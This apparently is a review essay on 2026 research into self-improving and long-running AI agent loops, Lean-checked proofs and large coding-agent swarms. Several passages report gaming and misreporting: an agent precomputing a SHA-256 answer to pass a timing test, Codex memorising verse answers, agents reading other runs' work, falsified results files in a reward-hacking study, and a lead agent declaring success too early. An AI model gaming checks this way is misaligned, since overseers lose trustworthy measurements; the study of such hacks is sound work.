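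The evidence is weaker where no benchmark exists. When the system wrote scientific papers, a panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of them, compared with 21.8% of those from the search with a fixed evaluator. One of the four reviewers came from the system itself, and no people judged the papers. The reviewers' individual acceptance rates for the system's papers ranged from 5% to 86%. On Olympiad mathematics, the evolved agent's proofs averaged 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a system designed by people. Without the grader that had evolved alongside the agent, the averages were 4.03 for the agent and 4.08 for the system designed by people.

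Changing the evaluator did correct a bias toward AI-written papers. The reviewer from the fixed search accepted them 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human ones. After each replacement, Iacob and colleagues also tested the next reviewer on the AI-written papers that the old one had accepted, and rewarded it for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted AI-written and human papers at similar rates, but was somewhat less accurate on the labelled papers.

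### Editing the improvement procedure

The Darwin Gödel Machine used a fixed, human-written procedure to generate the instructions for deciding what to improve. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that procedure editable too. Each hyperagent contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits both the task agent and itself. The methods for choosing parent agents and evaluating agents stayed fixed in the main experiments.

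This system did about as well as the earlier one on Polyglot, but it also worked outside coding. Over 100 rounds, it learned to predict whether conferences had accepted research papers and to write reward functions for training a simulated robot. Its median accuracy on held-out papers was 71%, compared with 0% for the unmodified Darwin Gödel Machine and 59% for a version that people had adapted to the task. With five runs each, the difference between 71% and 59% was not statistically significant.

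The meta agents gave themselves a record of past scores and a memory for storing conclusions. According to one entry, a change meant to correct an overly harsh paper reviewer had gone too far, and the reviewer now accepted 94% of papers. In the next edit, the meta agent used this entry to adjust the criteria again.

*The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* (2026) proposes a scale for comparing self-improving systems, modelled on the levels of driving automation. At level 1, people make every change. At level 2, the system suggests changes, and people check and apply them. At level 3, the system improves itself by a fixed procedure. At level 4, it also rewrites the procedure, within a limited field, and at level 5 this ability extends to a wide and changing range of tasks. By these definitions, the Darwin Gödel Machine seems to fall between levels 3 and 4, because improved agents make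 the edits but a fixed procedure determines what they edit. Hyperagents come closer to level 4. The scale ranks systems mostly by what they can change and where, so a higher level does not mean faster improvement.

### Do the gains hold on other tasks and models?

A search can adapt an agent to the tasks that guide the search, so the table compares scores on those tasks with scores on the full benchmark. For TerminalBench, the table shows the agent with the best search score in the run that used a judge.

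| System and benchmark | Tasks used in the search | Full benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, Polyglot | 14.0% → 38.0% | 14.2% → 30.7% |
| Hyperagents, Polyglot | 14.0% → 34.0% | 8.4% → 26.7% |
| SIFT with Qwen3-Coder-30B, Polyglot | 16% → 38% | 20.0% → 31.1% |
| SIFT, TerminalBench | 28% → 38% | 29.2% → 28.1% |

Polyglot scores also rose on the full benchmark, but by less than on the tasks used in the search. The full benchmark includes those tasks, so this comparison understates the difference between search tasks and new ones. If the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent again solved 38% of its 50 search tasks, it solved about 29% of the other 175. That would be a gain of roughly 14 points on new tasks, compared with 24 on the search tasks.

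Some improvements also carried over between benchmarks. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as high as the agent that evolved on Polyglot. The Polyglot agent scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, up from 20.0%.

How much of the gain carried over to other models depended on the benchmark. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the older Claude model, the original SWE-bench agent solved 19.0% of the tasks and the evolved one 59.5%. On Polyglot, where the search had used o3-mini, the evolved agent beat the original by only about one point with either of two Claude models. SIFT's Polyglot harnesses, however, also improved the results of two newer OpenAI models. A harness may therefore fix a weakness that many models share, or one that matters mainly to the model used in the search.

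### Better editors or a longer search?

The *Hyperagents* experiments directly tested whether later versions make better edits. The researchers took meta agents that had evolved on paper review and robotics, stopped them from changing further, and gave them 50 rounds to build an agent for grading Olympiad mathematics solutions, a new task.

| What came from the earlier runs | Median gain in grading accuracy after 50 rounds |
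|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 points |
| Task agent only | 10 points |
| Meta agent only | 62 points |
| Both | 63 points |

This is strong evidence that the evolved meta agents were better editors than the original. The size of the gain is harder to interpret. The starting agent scored zero only because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so part of the 62 points came from fixing the format, which the original meta agent usually failed to do within 50 rounds.

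Compounding would require the editors to keep getting better, and their improvement to speed up progress. The experiment compared editors from only two stages, the start and a later point chosen because its descendants had improved. It therefore cannot show whether editing skill was still growing or had jumped once, for example when the agent gained a memory.

A longer experiment suggests that the advantage did not keep growing. This time the meta agents could keep changing themselves, and each run lasted 200 rounds. Runs that began with evolved hyperagents reached a median accuracy of 64%, compared with 61% for those that began with the original, a difference that could be due to chance. The evolved editors had already reached 63% after 50 rounds without changing themselves. Higher scores were possible, since a grader designed by people scored 67% and a run that started from that grader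 reached 70%. Zhang and colleagues write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

To measure compounding, researchers could take the editors from rounds such as 0, 50, 100 and 150 of one run, give each the same starting agent and the same budget, and test the resulting agents on new tasks. If the gains grew from one editor to the next, the loop would be getting better at improving itself. If they stopped growing after round 50, later progress would come from continued search.

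Changes from outside the loop can matter as much as self-editing. Switching the finished Darwin Gödel Machine agent to Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised its SWE-bench score from 50.0% to 59.5% without further edits. That 9.5-point gain is nearly as large as the 11 points gained over 80 rounds by letting edited agents, instead of the original, make the edits.

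## Long research loops with a measured score

Most agent loops work on something other than their own harness, such as a program, a model or a proof. The agent can then get better at finding improvements only through the files and notes it leaves for itself. But these loops often run for hundreds of rounds, so they show more clearly what happens once the easy gains run out.

The best-known example is autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. Its agent tries to improve a program that trains a small language model. The agent may change almost anything in the training file, including the model's design, but not the file that prepares the data and measures the result. A person writes its instructions in a third file. Each experiment trains a new model for five minutes, then measures its validation loss, which is how badly the model predicts text it did not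 see in training. The agent keeps the change if the loss falls and otherwise restores the old version. According to the launch post quoted in Garry's List's *Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab*, the kept changes build up as a series of saved versions. The fixed time makes very different models comparable, but it also favours changes that lower the loss within five minutes.

Karpathy's agent tried about 700 changes in about two days and kept about 20. Together, those 20 made a larger model train about 11% faster.

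### Seven hundred tests on one set of data

Using the same validation text for every experiment lets some useless changes through. Suppose none of the 700 changes had any effect and the losses differed only by luck. The agent keeps a change if its result beats all earlier ones. Counting the starting version, the nth result is the best so far with probability 1/n, so the expected number of kept changes is

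1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/701 ≈ 6.1

About six worthless changes would therefore pass the gate. A change may also lower the loss on this text but not on others, and repeating the experiment on the same text would not reveal that.

The result on the larger model is good evidence that much of the gain was real, because changes kept only through luck in five-minute runs of a small model would not make a larger one train faster. However, the 11% is the combined effect of about 20 changes, some of which may do nothing. To find out which ones help, a researcher would have to remove each in turn, train several models without it and test them on new text.

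### Independent runs, different plateaus

*Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas and colleagues, 2026) studies how such loops level off. A coding agent worked on 13 tasks, such as packing shapes into the smallest possible rectangle, scheduling jobs on machines and training a tiny image classifier, and a program scored every submission. Some runs lasted more than four days, and budgets ranged from about $60 to $1,000.

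On one programming-contest problem, eight runs with the same model and instructions reached best scores between 68 and 100. Each run went long stretches without improving, and the gaps between runs remained wide even after much more computation. Someone who saw only the run that ended at 68 could easily have concluded that the agent had reached its limit.

The researchers had a language model describe the method behind each submission and judge which submissions used similar methods, then turned these judgements into a map. Most runs stayed in one region of the map, which Cai and colleagues call an "idea basin", and kept refining one family of ideas. On another contest problem, the two best runs shared one family and all the others were in a second. In job scheduling, however, the runs moved freely between families. The map depends on one model's judgements of similarity, but it reproduced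 85% of the judgements that the researchers had held back to test it.

Runs of the same agent may differ most when a task is at the edge of its ability. Cai and colleagues tested this with three small models on logic puzzles of adjustable difficulty. Runs of the same model gave similar results when a puzzle was very easy or far too hard, and differed most when the model did about half as well as a standard solver. If the same holds for research tasks, a single run is least reliable as evidence of whether a loop can succeed on borderline problems, where people especially want to know.

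### Keep or discard

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, August 2026), a case study of one loop, shows how a plateau develops. An agent spent about ten weeks trying to improve an unusual type of image classifier. It ran roughly 100 experiments, one at a time, and kept a change only if accuracy rose. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, went from 69.7% to 96.6%. The first change the agent kept, which added a common component that the design had lacked, supplied 21.4 percentage points, or about 80% of the gain.

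| Experiments on CIFAR-10 | Changes accepted | Average gain per accepted change |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 67% | 5.71 points |
| 7–13 | 71% | 0.32 points |
| 14–42 | 21% | 0.17 points |
| After people widened the agent's options | 38% | 0.19 points |

After experiment 42, the researchers gave the agent access to published papers, allowed larger changes to the code and asked for new mechanisms. The share of experiments that changed the code itself, and not just its settings, rose from 5% to 76%. Accuracy rose by another 1.5 points, compared with about 1 point over the previous 29 experiments. Progress per experiment roughly doubled but remained far below the early rate. Because the researchers made all three changes at once, the study cannot show which of them mattered.

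Safdar and Saadeldin attribute much of the agent's caution to the keep-or-discard rule, which produces a greedy search. Suppose two changes each lower accuracy by one point on their own but raise it by five together. An agent that tests one change at a time rejects both and never tries the pair. The Darwin Gödel Machine avoided this by keeping weaker versions too.

In the last phase, on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, the agent made 18 attempts and accepted two, which together raised accuracy from 77.65% to 77.91%. The agent wrote in its notes that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but next proposed another small variation. After a bold idea failed, it usually went back to safe ones for several rounds, even when its instructions allowed another bold attempt.

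Some of the early gains also failed to carry over when the researchers moved to a larger model and CIFAR-100, a dataset with more kinds of image. A note that a change "works" can therefore become wrong when the task changes. Turning off drop-path, which randomly skips parts of the network during training, had raised the score by 0.46 points on CIFAR-10 but lowered it by 0.60 on CIFAR-100. The effects of two other settings reversed in the same way, and the agent checked them again only after a person told it to.

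All this comes from one run of one agent, and many of the later gains were fractions of a point. Safdar and Saadeldin suggest remedies they did not test, including several parallel designs and a regular quota of bold experiments.

### Getting a stalled run moving

Cai and colleagues tested a form of parallel search. Four agents first work separately, each with about 6% of the budget, and the best one continues alone. When a third of the budget has been used, and again at two-thirds, four new agents receive copies of the current agent's files but none of its conversation. They work separately for a while, and the best of them takes over.

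The table shows average scores on 11 of the tasks. On each task, 0 is the worst run by any of the four methods and 1 is the best.

| Method, with equal budgets | Average score |
|---|---|
| One continuous run | 0.45 |
| Fresh conversation, one agent | 0.55 |
| Four agents, conversation kept | 0.57 |
| Four agents, fresh conversations | 0.71 |

Over all 13 tasks, the full method averaged 0.78, compared with 0.47 for one continuous run and 0.54 for the best of four separate runs with a quarter of the budget each. It had the highest average on every task except a code-breaking one, where a continuous run did better. The scale can make small differences look large. The full method averaged 72.8 on one task, compared with 72.6 for the continuous runs, and 57.5 on another, compared with 23.7.

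Deleting the conversation helped even though the harness was already summarizing older parts of it. A summary apparently keeps enough of the earlier reasoning to keep the agent working on similar ideas. In one run of the shape-packing task, three of the four new agents continued their predecessor's approach. The fourth switched to a different one immediately, and the run went on to score 93.9, compared with a median of 84.6 for continuous runs.

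Telling an agent to try something different had no measurable effect. Half of the new agents received such an instruction, and they won 81 of 178 rounds (46%). This fits the behaviour of Safdar and Saadeldin's agent, which told itself to change direction but did not.

Detecting a plateau automatically was also difficult. In early tests, the harness was supposed to start new agents when progress stopped, but in 15 of 25 runs it never did before the budget ran out. One reason was that even tiny improvements counted as progress and restarted the wait. A loop that stops or changes course only after several rounds without progress could have the same problem.

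Specific advice from a person can help where a general instruction does not. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), an agent had to build a benchmark that other agents would find hard. After five rounds, Meta's model Muse Spark still scored above 92 out of 100 on it. The researchers then continued the run in two branches. In one, a person gave three instructions about how to build the tasks, such as using complete source files instead of short excerpts. Muse Spark scored 64.2 on the best valid benchmark from that branch, compared with 88.1 in the branch without advice. However, each branch ran only once, and independent runs can differ a lot.

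### What experience is worth

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Final Scores* that an agent's accumulated experience usually helps with its next step. They ran seven models on 36 research and engineering tasks, three times each, with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. About halfway through a run, they made a copy that kept the current solution but deleted the conversation, the notes and the comments in the code. They then compared the next solution from each version on a scale from 0 to 1. Six of the seven models did better with their experience, with gains ranging from 0.04 for Claude Opus 4.7 to 0.15 for LongCat-2.0. Kimi-K2.7-Code did slightly worse.

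This is compatible with Cai and colleagues' results. Their new agents lost the conversation but kept all the files, including any notes, and had time to develop a new approach before the harness compared them. Li, Yang and colleagues deleted the notes too and looked only at the next solution. Experience can help an agent avoid a known dead end in the next round but also keep it working within the wrong family of ideas for the next hundred rounds. Some individual cases in *Beyond Final Scores* also showed this second effect.

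Gains can compound across tasks only if lessons from one task help with another. Li, Yang and colleagues had each model write down what it had learned from a completed task, then use those lessons on other tasks of the same type. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average score rose by 0.093, mainly because its lessons about checking and restoring work prevented complete failures. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average score fell by 0.017. Gemini also picked up a shortcut from one of its own lessons. On a task that measured how fast a program could compute a SHA-256 hash (a kind of digital fingerprint), its program computed the answer during the warm-up and returned the stored copy during the timed test, which raised its best score by 0.62 without making the computation faster. Cheating can thus spread through an agent's own lessons as well as from one agent to another. The experiment covered only one transfer, so it does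 not show whether lessons keep helping over a long series of tasks.

The same study suggests why plateaus are common. The researchers examined the best of three solutions for each pairing of model and task, 252 in all, and counted only three as new methods. Most of the rest adapted or combined known techniques. A model sorted the solutions first, and people reviewed only those it had marked as new, so the count may be too low. But if agents mostly draw on known techniques, a loop's progress will slow once it has tried the ones that suit the task.

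### Memorised verses

A score can also keep improving after real progress has stopped. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) ran an autoresearch loop for an app that helps people memorise the Quran. The agents had to write a program that reads an imperfect speech-recognition transcript, identifies the verses recited, splits the transcript by verse and rejects recordings of anything else. The score was the sum of three error rates, so lower was better, and the empty starting program scored 2.0. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 had three runs each, with a limit of one hour or 30 experiments.

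All six runs arrived at much the same algorithm. Claude stopped after 12 or 13 experiments with an average error of 0.078. Codex was only moderately ahead after 13 experiments, but it continued for up to 30 and reached 0.007. Many of its later gains came from memorised answers. Codex's final programs contained between 19 and 41 verse numbers, while Claude's contained none. One Codex program linked a particular garbled transcript directly to the right verse. The instructions did not forbid memorising, and the failure report printed the correct verses, which made them easy to copy.

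The researchers then repeated the experiment with 151 visible recordings and 107 hidden ones. They removed the correct answers from the failure report, told both agents about the hidden set, and isolated each run from the others.

| Average error | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, visible recordings | 0.078 | 0.007 |
| Second experiment, visible recordings | 0.069 | 0.020 |
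| Second experiment, hidden recordings | 0.121 | 0.251 |
| Hidden recordings, verse errors only | 0.121 | 0.085 |

Codex no longer memorised any verses. Its total error on the hidden recordings was higher only because one run accepted a recording that was not a recitation. There were just two such recordings, so this mistake added 0.5 to the run's score. Codex's programs were better than Claude's at finding and dividing verses, so the agent that had memorised answers in the first experiment produced the better general algorithm in the second. The researchers say they had expected the opposite.

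With three runs each on one task, the results describe only these programs and this harness. They do not show that Codex maximises scores by nature while Claude does not. The redesign also changed four things at once, so it is unclear how much the warning about hidden recordings contributed.

The isolation was necessary because agents had found information that the researchers did not mean to give them. One Codex run read another agent's unfinished solution through the project's shared version history, and Claude twice saved notes addressed to future runs. The researchers discarded and restarted the affected runs. The best program from the second experiment had an error of 0.079 on the hidden recordings, compared with 0.760 for the program that people had built for the app over several months. The new program has since replaced the old one. The researchers say the comparison favoured the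 old program because people had tuned it on about 20 of the recordings in the collection, an advantage no agent had. But nobody had designed the old program for this score, and the researchers used the hidden recordings to choose the best new program. A gap this large is hard to attribute to that choice alone.

### One command in 264

Memorised answers are rarely as easy to count as verse numbers. Li, Jin and colleagues collected 169 research-agent runs that contained reward hacking, such as adding the test data to the training data or writing a false results file. A typical run had 264 commands, one of which was a hack, and the median share of hacking commands was 0.6%.

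That figure shows how hard hacks can be to detect, not how often agents cheat. The researchers chose these runs because they contained hacks, and had inserted the hacks themselves in 128 of them. In their early experiments, agents rarely cheated when the instructions explicitly prohibited it.

The researchers asked eight models to read each run and identify the hacking commands. The best, Claude Opus 5, found 73% of them on average, and 70% of the commands it flagged were hacks. Since every run contained at least one hack, the test does not measure how often a model would wrongly flag a run without hacks. Human judgement can also be necessary. Li, Jin and colleagues report that METR needed the maintainer of a model-training contest to separate legitimate speed gains from brittle tricks, such as stopping training as soon as the target loss appeared.

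### Loops that check proofs

In mathematics, agents' proofs can be checked by Lean, a program that won't accept a false proof because of luck or memorised answers. It accepts a theorem only if every step of the proof, written in a formal language, follows from its axioms and from results it has already checked. An agent can fail 10,000 times without making a false proof any more likely to pass, whereas in autoresearch every extra experiment is another chance for a useless change to look good. Errors also don't accumulate, because each proved result is safe to use in the next proof.

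Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes a run that used this kind of gate, in which Claude wrote a formal proof of the theorem in about eleven days. Mathematicians had known a proof since the 1990s, but translating it into Lean meant proving thousands of smaller results that depend on one another. The finished proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and leaves no gaps.

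An exact check prevents decline but does not guarantee progress. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) reports that an agent that used Lean to check its proofs solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. On the other problems, the loop could use its whole budget and produce nothing. A much simpler agent, which alternated between writing a proof and checking it, solved the same nine Erdős problems but cost more on the hardest ones. Much of the success seems to have come from the check, and the more elaborate design mainly saved money.

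By December 2026, teams of agents were proving much harder results. On 2 December, Google DeepMind released a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, which dates from the 1980s. The conjecture concerns number systems in which a number can have more than one prime factorisation. In the whole numbers extended with √−5, for instance, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5), and none of these factors breaks down further. Each such system has a class group, a finite structure that measures how badly unique factorisation fails.

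The new theorem concerns the elements of the class group that give the identity, the group's equivalent of zero, when five copies of the element are combined. These elements form a subgroup whose size is 1, 5, 25 or a higher power of 5. DeepMind's agents proved that the average size of this subgroup is exactly 2 for imaginary quadratic fields, which are number systems built from square roots of negative numbers. If only sizes 1 and 5 occurred, an average of 2 would mean that a quarter of the fields had a subgroup of size 5. A second paper proved that a positive proportion of quadratic fields have a class group whose size is divisible by 3.

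According to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026), a system of agents called Cogentic, running on an internal version of Gemini 4, found and developed the proofs. DeepMind said that Lean had checked the main theorems of both papers and that it would publish the Lean code soon. The mathematician Carlo Pagano guided the system and also used a second research agent, Aletheia 2. Pagano had written his doctorate under Hendrik Lenstra, one of the two mathematicians who made the conjecture (Faisal, *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture*, 2026). Without a comparison run that left out his guidance, we can't tell how much of the result depended on it.

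Another Google proof needed less human direction. It settled the three-dimensional case of Hadwiger's covering conjecture, which says that eight slightly smaller copies of any solid without dents can cover it. *Hadwiger's Covering Conjecture in Three Dimensions* (2026) credits the discovery to an experimental harness on Gemini 4 Carbon "with minimal human steering" from Dror Aiger and Goran Žužić. Agents also produced the Lean check, but people still spent considerable time making the written proof clearer for readers.

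### Which theorem to prove

People also have to make sure that the formal statement matches what they mean. Lean would accept a valid proof of a theorem that contains a wrong definition, much as the sales-report test accepted a program that had lost the rule about refunds.

A correct proof of the right statement may still not be worth having. Lean accepts proofs of 1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 3 and so on, so a loop scored on the number of theorems it proves could raise its score forever without telling mathematicians anything new. Cogentic's result matters because mathematicians had cared about the conjecture for four decades without being able to prove this case. They had judged it worth proving long before the loop began.

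Some researchers grade importance separately. Feng, Jung and colleagues, who developed the original Aletheia, sorted its results in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026) on a scale that goes up to "major advance" and "landmark breakthrough". In February 2026, they placed none above "publishable research". Lean could not have assigned these grades, because they depend on what other mathematicians know and want to know.

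In Li, Jin and colleagues' benchmark experiment, an agent that decided for itself what its benchmark should test built one so easy that Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100. When people gave the agent a detailed brief and selected source material for it, it built two benchmarks on which Opus 5 scored 65.9 and 84.4. A one-sentence brief helped less, with scores of 83.1 and 90.7. This is some evidence of how agents choose problems for themselves, but the agent had only one run without direction, so its choice of topic may have been unlucky.

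These scores measure difficulty, and a model judged whether each benchmark was useful, so the experiment cannot show whether researchers needed any of them. Li, Jin and colleagues call choosing meaningful problems "a judgment we do not yet know how to delegate".

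## Reports from large groups of coding agents

Building a large program is a less clear target than lowering one error rate or proving one theorem, because thousands of parts must work together and people must be able to change the program later. Companies that sell coding agents have tried to build such programs with hundreds or thousands of agents at once. Their evidence is weaker than a controlled comparison because they mostly describe single runs in blog posts, but their groups are far larger than the teams in the experiments on delegation.

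### Equal agents and shared locks

*Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Wilson Lin, early 2026) describes Cursor's first attempt, which gave every agent the same rank. Agents used a shared file to see what others were doing and claim a task. Each agent had to lock the file before changing it, so that two agents wouldn't take the same task. Agents held locks too long or failed to release them, and twenty agents got through about as much work as two or three.

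Lin then dropped the locks and rejected an agent's update only if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This reduced the waiting, but agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes because none of them was responsible for the whole project. The code kept changing for long periods without getting closer to the goal.

Separating planners from workers worked better. The planners explored the code, created tasks, and could start sub-planners for parts of the project. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decided whether to continue, and the next cycle started fresh.

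*Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin's longer account from February, describes several failed versions of this design. In one, a single lead agent had to plan, start workers, review and merge their code, and decide when the project was finished. It stopped agents for no clear reason, did work itself and announced success too early. In the final design, the main planner writes no code. Workers report concerns and departures from the plan along with their results, so the planner can revise the plan.

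Lin also removed the judge. An "integrator" agent had checked all work before it was merged, but hundreds of workers had to wait for it, so Lin removed it too. It is unclear from the two accounts whether the judge was still in place for the browser run described below. To limit drift, agents rewrote their notes instead of adding to them and received reminders of their goal, but Lin wrote in January that the system still needed "periodic fresh starts to combat drift and tunnel vision".

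### A browser in a week

Cursor tested the system by having it build a web browser, later called FastRender. The agents ran for about a week and wrote over a million lines of code. Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, reports that about 2,000 agents were running at the peak. Once a run had started, people could stop it but not redirect it. If the results were poor, Lin rewrote the instructions before the next run. For example, an early version had a structure that could not grow into a full browser, and he blamed his own specification for this.

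The agents could check their work against official web standards, the Rust compiler (which rejects many kinds of faulty code) and reference images of correctly displayed pages. When Lin required every change to be perfect, one small error could halt the whole system, because many agents rushed to fix it and got in one another's way. He therefore let small errors through and reports that their rate stayed "small and constant".

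This is what the simple error model predicts when agents repair mistakes at a steady rate. But Lin published no error counts, and agents can repair only the errors they notice. For example, a compiler will catch a misspelled function name but won't detect that nobody wanted a feature.

Outsiders found that Cursor's browser partly worked. When Cursor first announced it, its automated checks were failing and it had no build instructions. After Cursor added instructions, Willison built the browser and opened Google's home page and his own website (*Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, 2026). Both were readable and looked mostly right, but had visible faults, such as a huge plus sign near a search button. JavaScript, which many websites need, did not work because one of the agents had switched it off while others were still building that part. A Cursor engineer told Goldman that he "wouldn't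 download it and delete Chrome today" (*Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, 2026).

FastRender's code was hard to maintain. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) gives it 2.1 stars out of 5 for architecture and 1.3 for maintainability. The maintainability score is in the bottom 5% of the systems the firm sees. The firm estimates that a change would take about four times as long as in a four-star program. The firm sells the software that produced these scores, and it did not test how well the browser displayed pages.

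A much smaller project raised doubts about whether the browser needed so much code. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) describes how a developer annoyed by the publicity around FastRender guided a single agent for three days and produced a basic browser in 20,000 lines, compared with about 1.6 million lines of Rust in Cursor's project. The two browsers have different features, so the 80-to-1 ratio does not show how much of Cursor's code was unnecessary. Still, Willison had expected such a project to need millions of lines and an elaborate multi-agent harness, but concluded that a basic browser needs neither.

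### SQLite from its manual

In July 2026, Cursor compared the harness from earlier in the year with a new one. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes how agents in each harness had to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual, without access to the internet or to SQLite's code or tests. Cursor graded their programs on millions of database queries with known answers. The agents did not know this test existed, so it was an external check, unlike the checks used during the browser run. Cursor's staff also looked through the finished code and the runs for cheating.

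Lin used four combinations of models and gave both harnesses the same time. In two combinations, either GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.5 did all the work. In the other two, Opus 4.8 or Fable 5 planned, and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 did the workers' tasks. The table compares the two harnesses. A merge conflict occurs when agents make changes to the same file that the system cannot combine automatically.

| Measure | Old harness | New harness |
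|---|---|---|
| Test score at four hours, all combinations | 11–77% | 73–85% |
| Merge conflicts, Grok 4.5 | over 70,000 | under 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the most contested file, Grok 4.5 | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate code packages, Grok 4.5 | 54 | 9 |
| Lines of code, Fable 5 and Composer 2.5 | 64,305 | 9,908 |
| Lines of code, Opus 4.8 and Composer 2.5 | 19,013 | 4,645 |

The old harness did worst with Grok 4.5. It saved 68,000 changes in the nearly two hours before Cursor paused the run, roughly 70 times the new harness's pace, but there were even more conflicts than changes, and they came faster as the run went on. The most contested file involved 1,173 different agents. By contrast, Lin had told Willison that most changes in the browser project caused no conflict. A browser may divide more easily into separate parts, or Grok 4.5 may have suited the old harness less well than the earlier models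 did.

With more time, all four combinations reached 100% on the new harness. The old harness also reached 100% with Fable 5, but with 6.5 times as much code, and 97% with Opus 4.8, with 4.1 times as much. The final test scores didn't show most of the difference between the harnesses. The test measured whether queries returned the right answers, not whether a person could maintain the program.

The comparison is good evidence that the new harness was better at this task, but several choices favoured it. Cursor picked a task that the old harness had already struggled with, and Lin reports only one run for each combination. He also left out GPT-5.6 Sol, the model he had wanted to use, because it fell into "runaway spirals" that he had not seen with other models. He thinks it reacted too strongly to literal or emphasised wording in the instructions, and he had no time to rewrite them. The new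 harness did better with all four combinations of models tested, but it may not do better with every model.

SQLite's code is also public, so the models had probably seen it in training. This should have helped both harnesses, but it makes the result a poor guide to programs that nobody has written before.

### What Cursor changed

Lin suspects that large groups of agents succeed mainly because each agent's context stays small. Planners never fill their context windows with code, while workers never need the whole plan. But the old harness also had planners and workers, so separating them cannot by itself explain why the new harness did better. Lin also did not report a graded run with a single agent and the same budget, which could show whether the separation helped. Controlled team comparisons found that whether it helps depends heavily on the task.

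Several other changes dealt with failures in the old runs. One failure was that planners unaware of each other built the same thing. With Grok 4.5, for example, the old harness produced three separate SQL packages. Planners now have to make design decisions themselves and ensure that no two parts of the tree decide the same question.

They also record their decisions in shared documents. Code that depends on a decision contains a reference to the document, and the compiler checks that reference. If one planner decides to store dates as text and another decides to store them as numbers, a third agent merges the documents and can use the references to find the code that has to change.

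Workers were bad at resolving merge conflicts. They usually overwrote the other agent's change or abandoned their own, so a neutral third agent now combines the two changes. Large files cause more conflicts because more agents work on them, so workers can also report a file that has grown too large. The system then blocks new changes to the file while another agent splits it up.

Agents had been reluctant to touch central code even when it needed changing. They are now allowed to break it deliberately if they leave a comment explaining why. Every part that depends on the old code then fails to compile, and the agent that hits the error reads the comment and updates its own part.

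Finally, Cursor stacked several reviewers. One might see a worker's whole transcript, another only the finished work and a third only the codebase, and some ran on different models. Three reviewers that each miss 30% of mistakes would together miss only 2.7% (0.3³) if their misses were independent, but still 30% if they all missed the same ones. Lin believes stacked review contributed a great deal, but he doesn't report how often reviewers missed mistakes or whether they missed the same ones. Model judges can share biases, so their independence would need testing.

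The new harness also had its own version control system, which records and combines changes, and a folder of notes that every agent received at the start. Cursor introduced all these features together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one helped. Repeating the runs with one feature switched off at a time would show this. People designed the features after studying earlier runs, so the progress between January and July is not an example of agents improving their own harness.

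Cursor was reporting on its own product, and its conclusions about cost favour what it sells. The run with Opus 4.8 as planner and Composer 2.5 as worker cost $1,339, compared with $10,565 for GPT-5.5 in both roles. Lin also calls Grok 4.5 "our cost-efficient frontier model". According to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, Elon Musk's company SpaceX had recently bought Cursor's maker for $60 billion.

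### Sixteen agents and a compiler

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an Anthropic experiment from February 2026 in which 16 agents running on Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler without planners. A C compiler translates C code into instructions a processor can run. Whenever an agent finished a task, the harness started a new session with an empty context window. The agents communicated only through the shared code, notes and task files.

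Carlini's agents also used locks, which had failed at Cursor. In Cursor's first system, all agents had to lock the same file. Carlini's agents each locked only their own task, by adding a small file named after it. If two agents claimed the same task, Git (a standard version control system) made the second choose another. Carlini's tests also gave the agents hundreds of separate failures to work on, at least at first.

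Even locks on single tasks can create a lot of extra work. In a small experiment by the developer kiankyars (2026), six agents built a database engine modelled on SQLite, and 84 of their 154 saved changes only claimed, released or cleaned up locks.

Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, Carlini's agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler at a cost of just under $20,000. It could build a working version of Linux for three types of processor, and it passed 99% of most compiler test suites. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, reviewed the code and called it a "competent textbook implementation" in *The Claude C Compiler*, as quoted by Willison.

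The project first stalled when the agents began to compile the Linux kernel. This was one huge task instead of hundreds of small ones, so all 16 agents found the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's work. Carlini got them moving again by giving them a better test. It compiled most of the files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If Linux then failed to run, the fault had to involve one of the files the agents' compiler had handled, so different agents could look for different bugs.

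Near the end, new features and bug fixes often broke working code, even after Carlini added automatic tests to block such changes, as he tried to remove the compiler's last limitations. One limitation was that the compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes of code for a part of starting Linux on x86 processors that has a 32-kilobyte limit, so the agents used GCC for that part. The compiler's programs also ran slower than GCC's, even with all of its own optimisations on and all of GCC's off.

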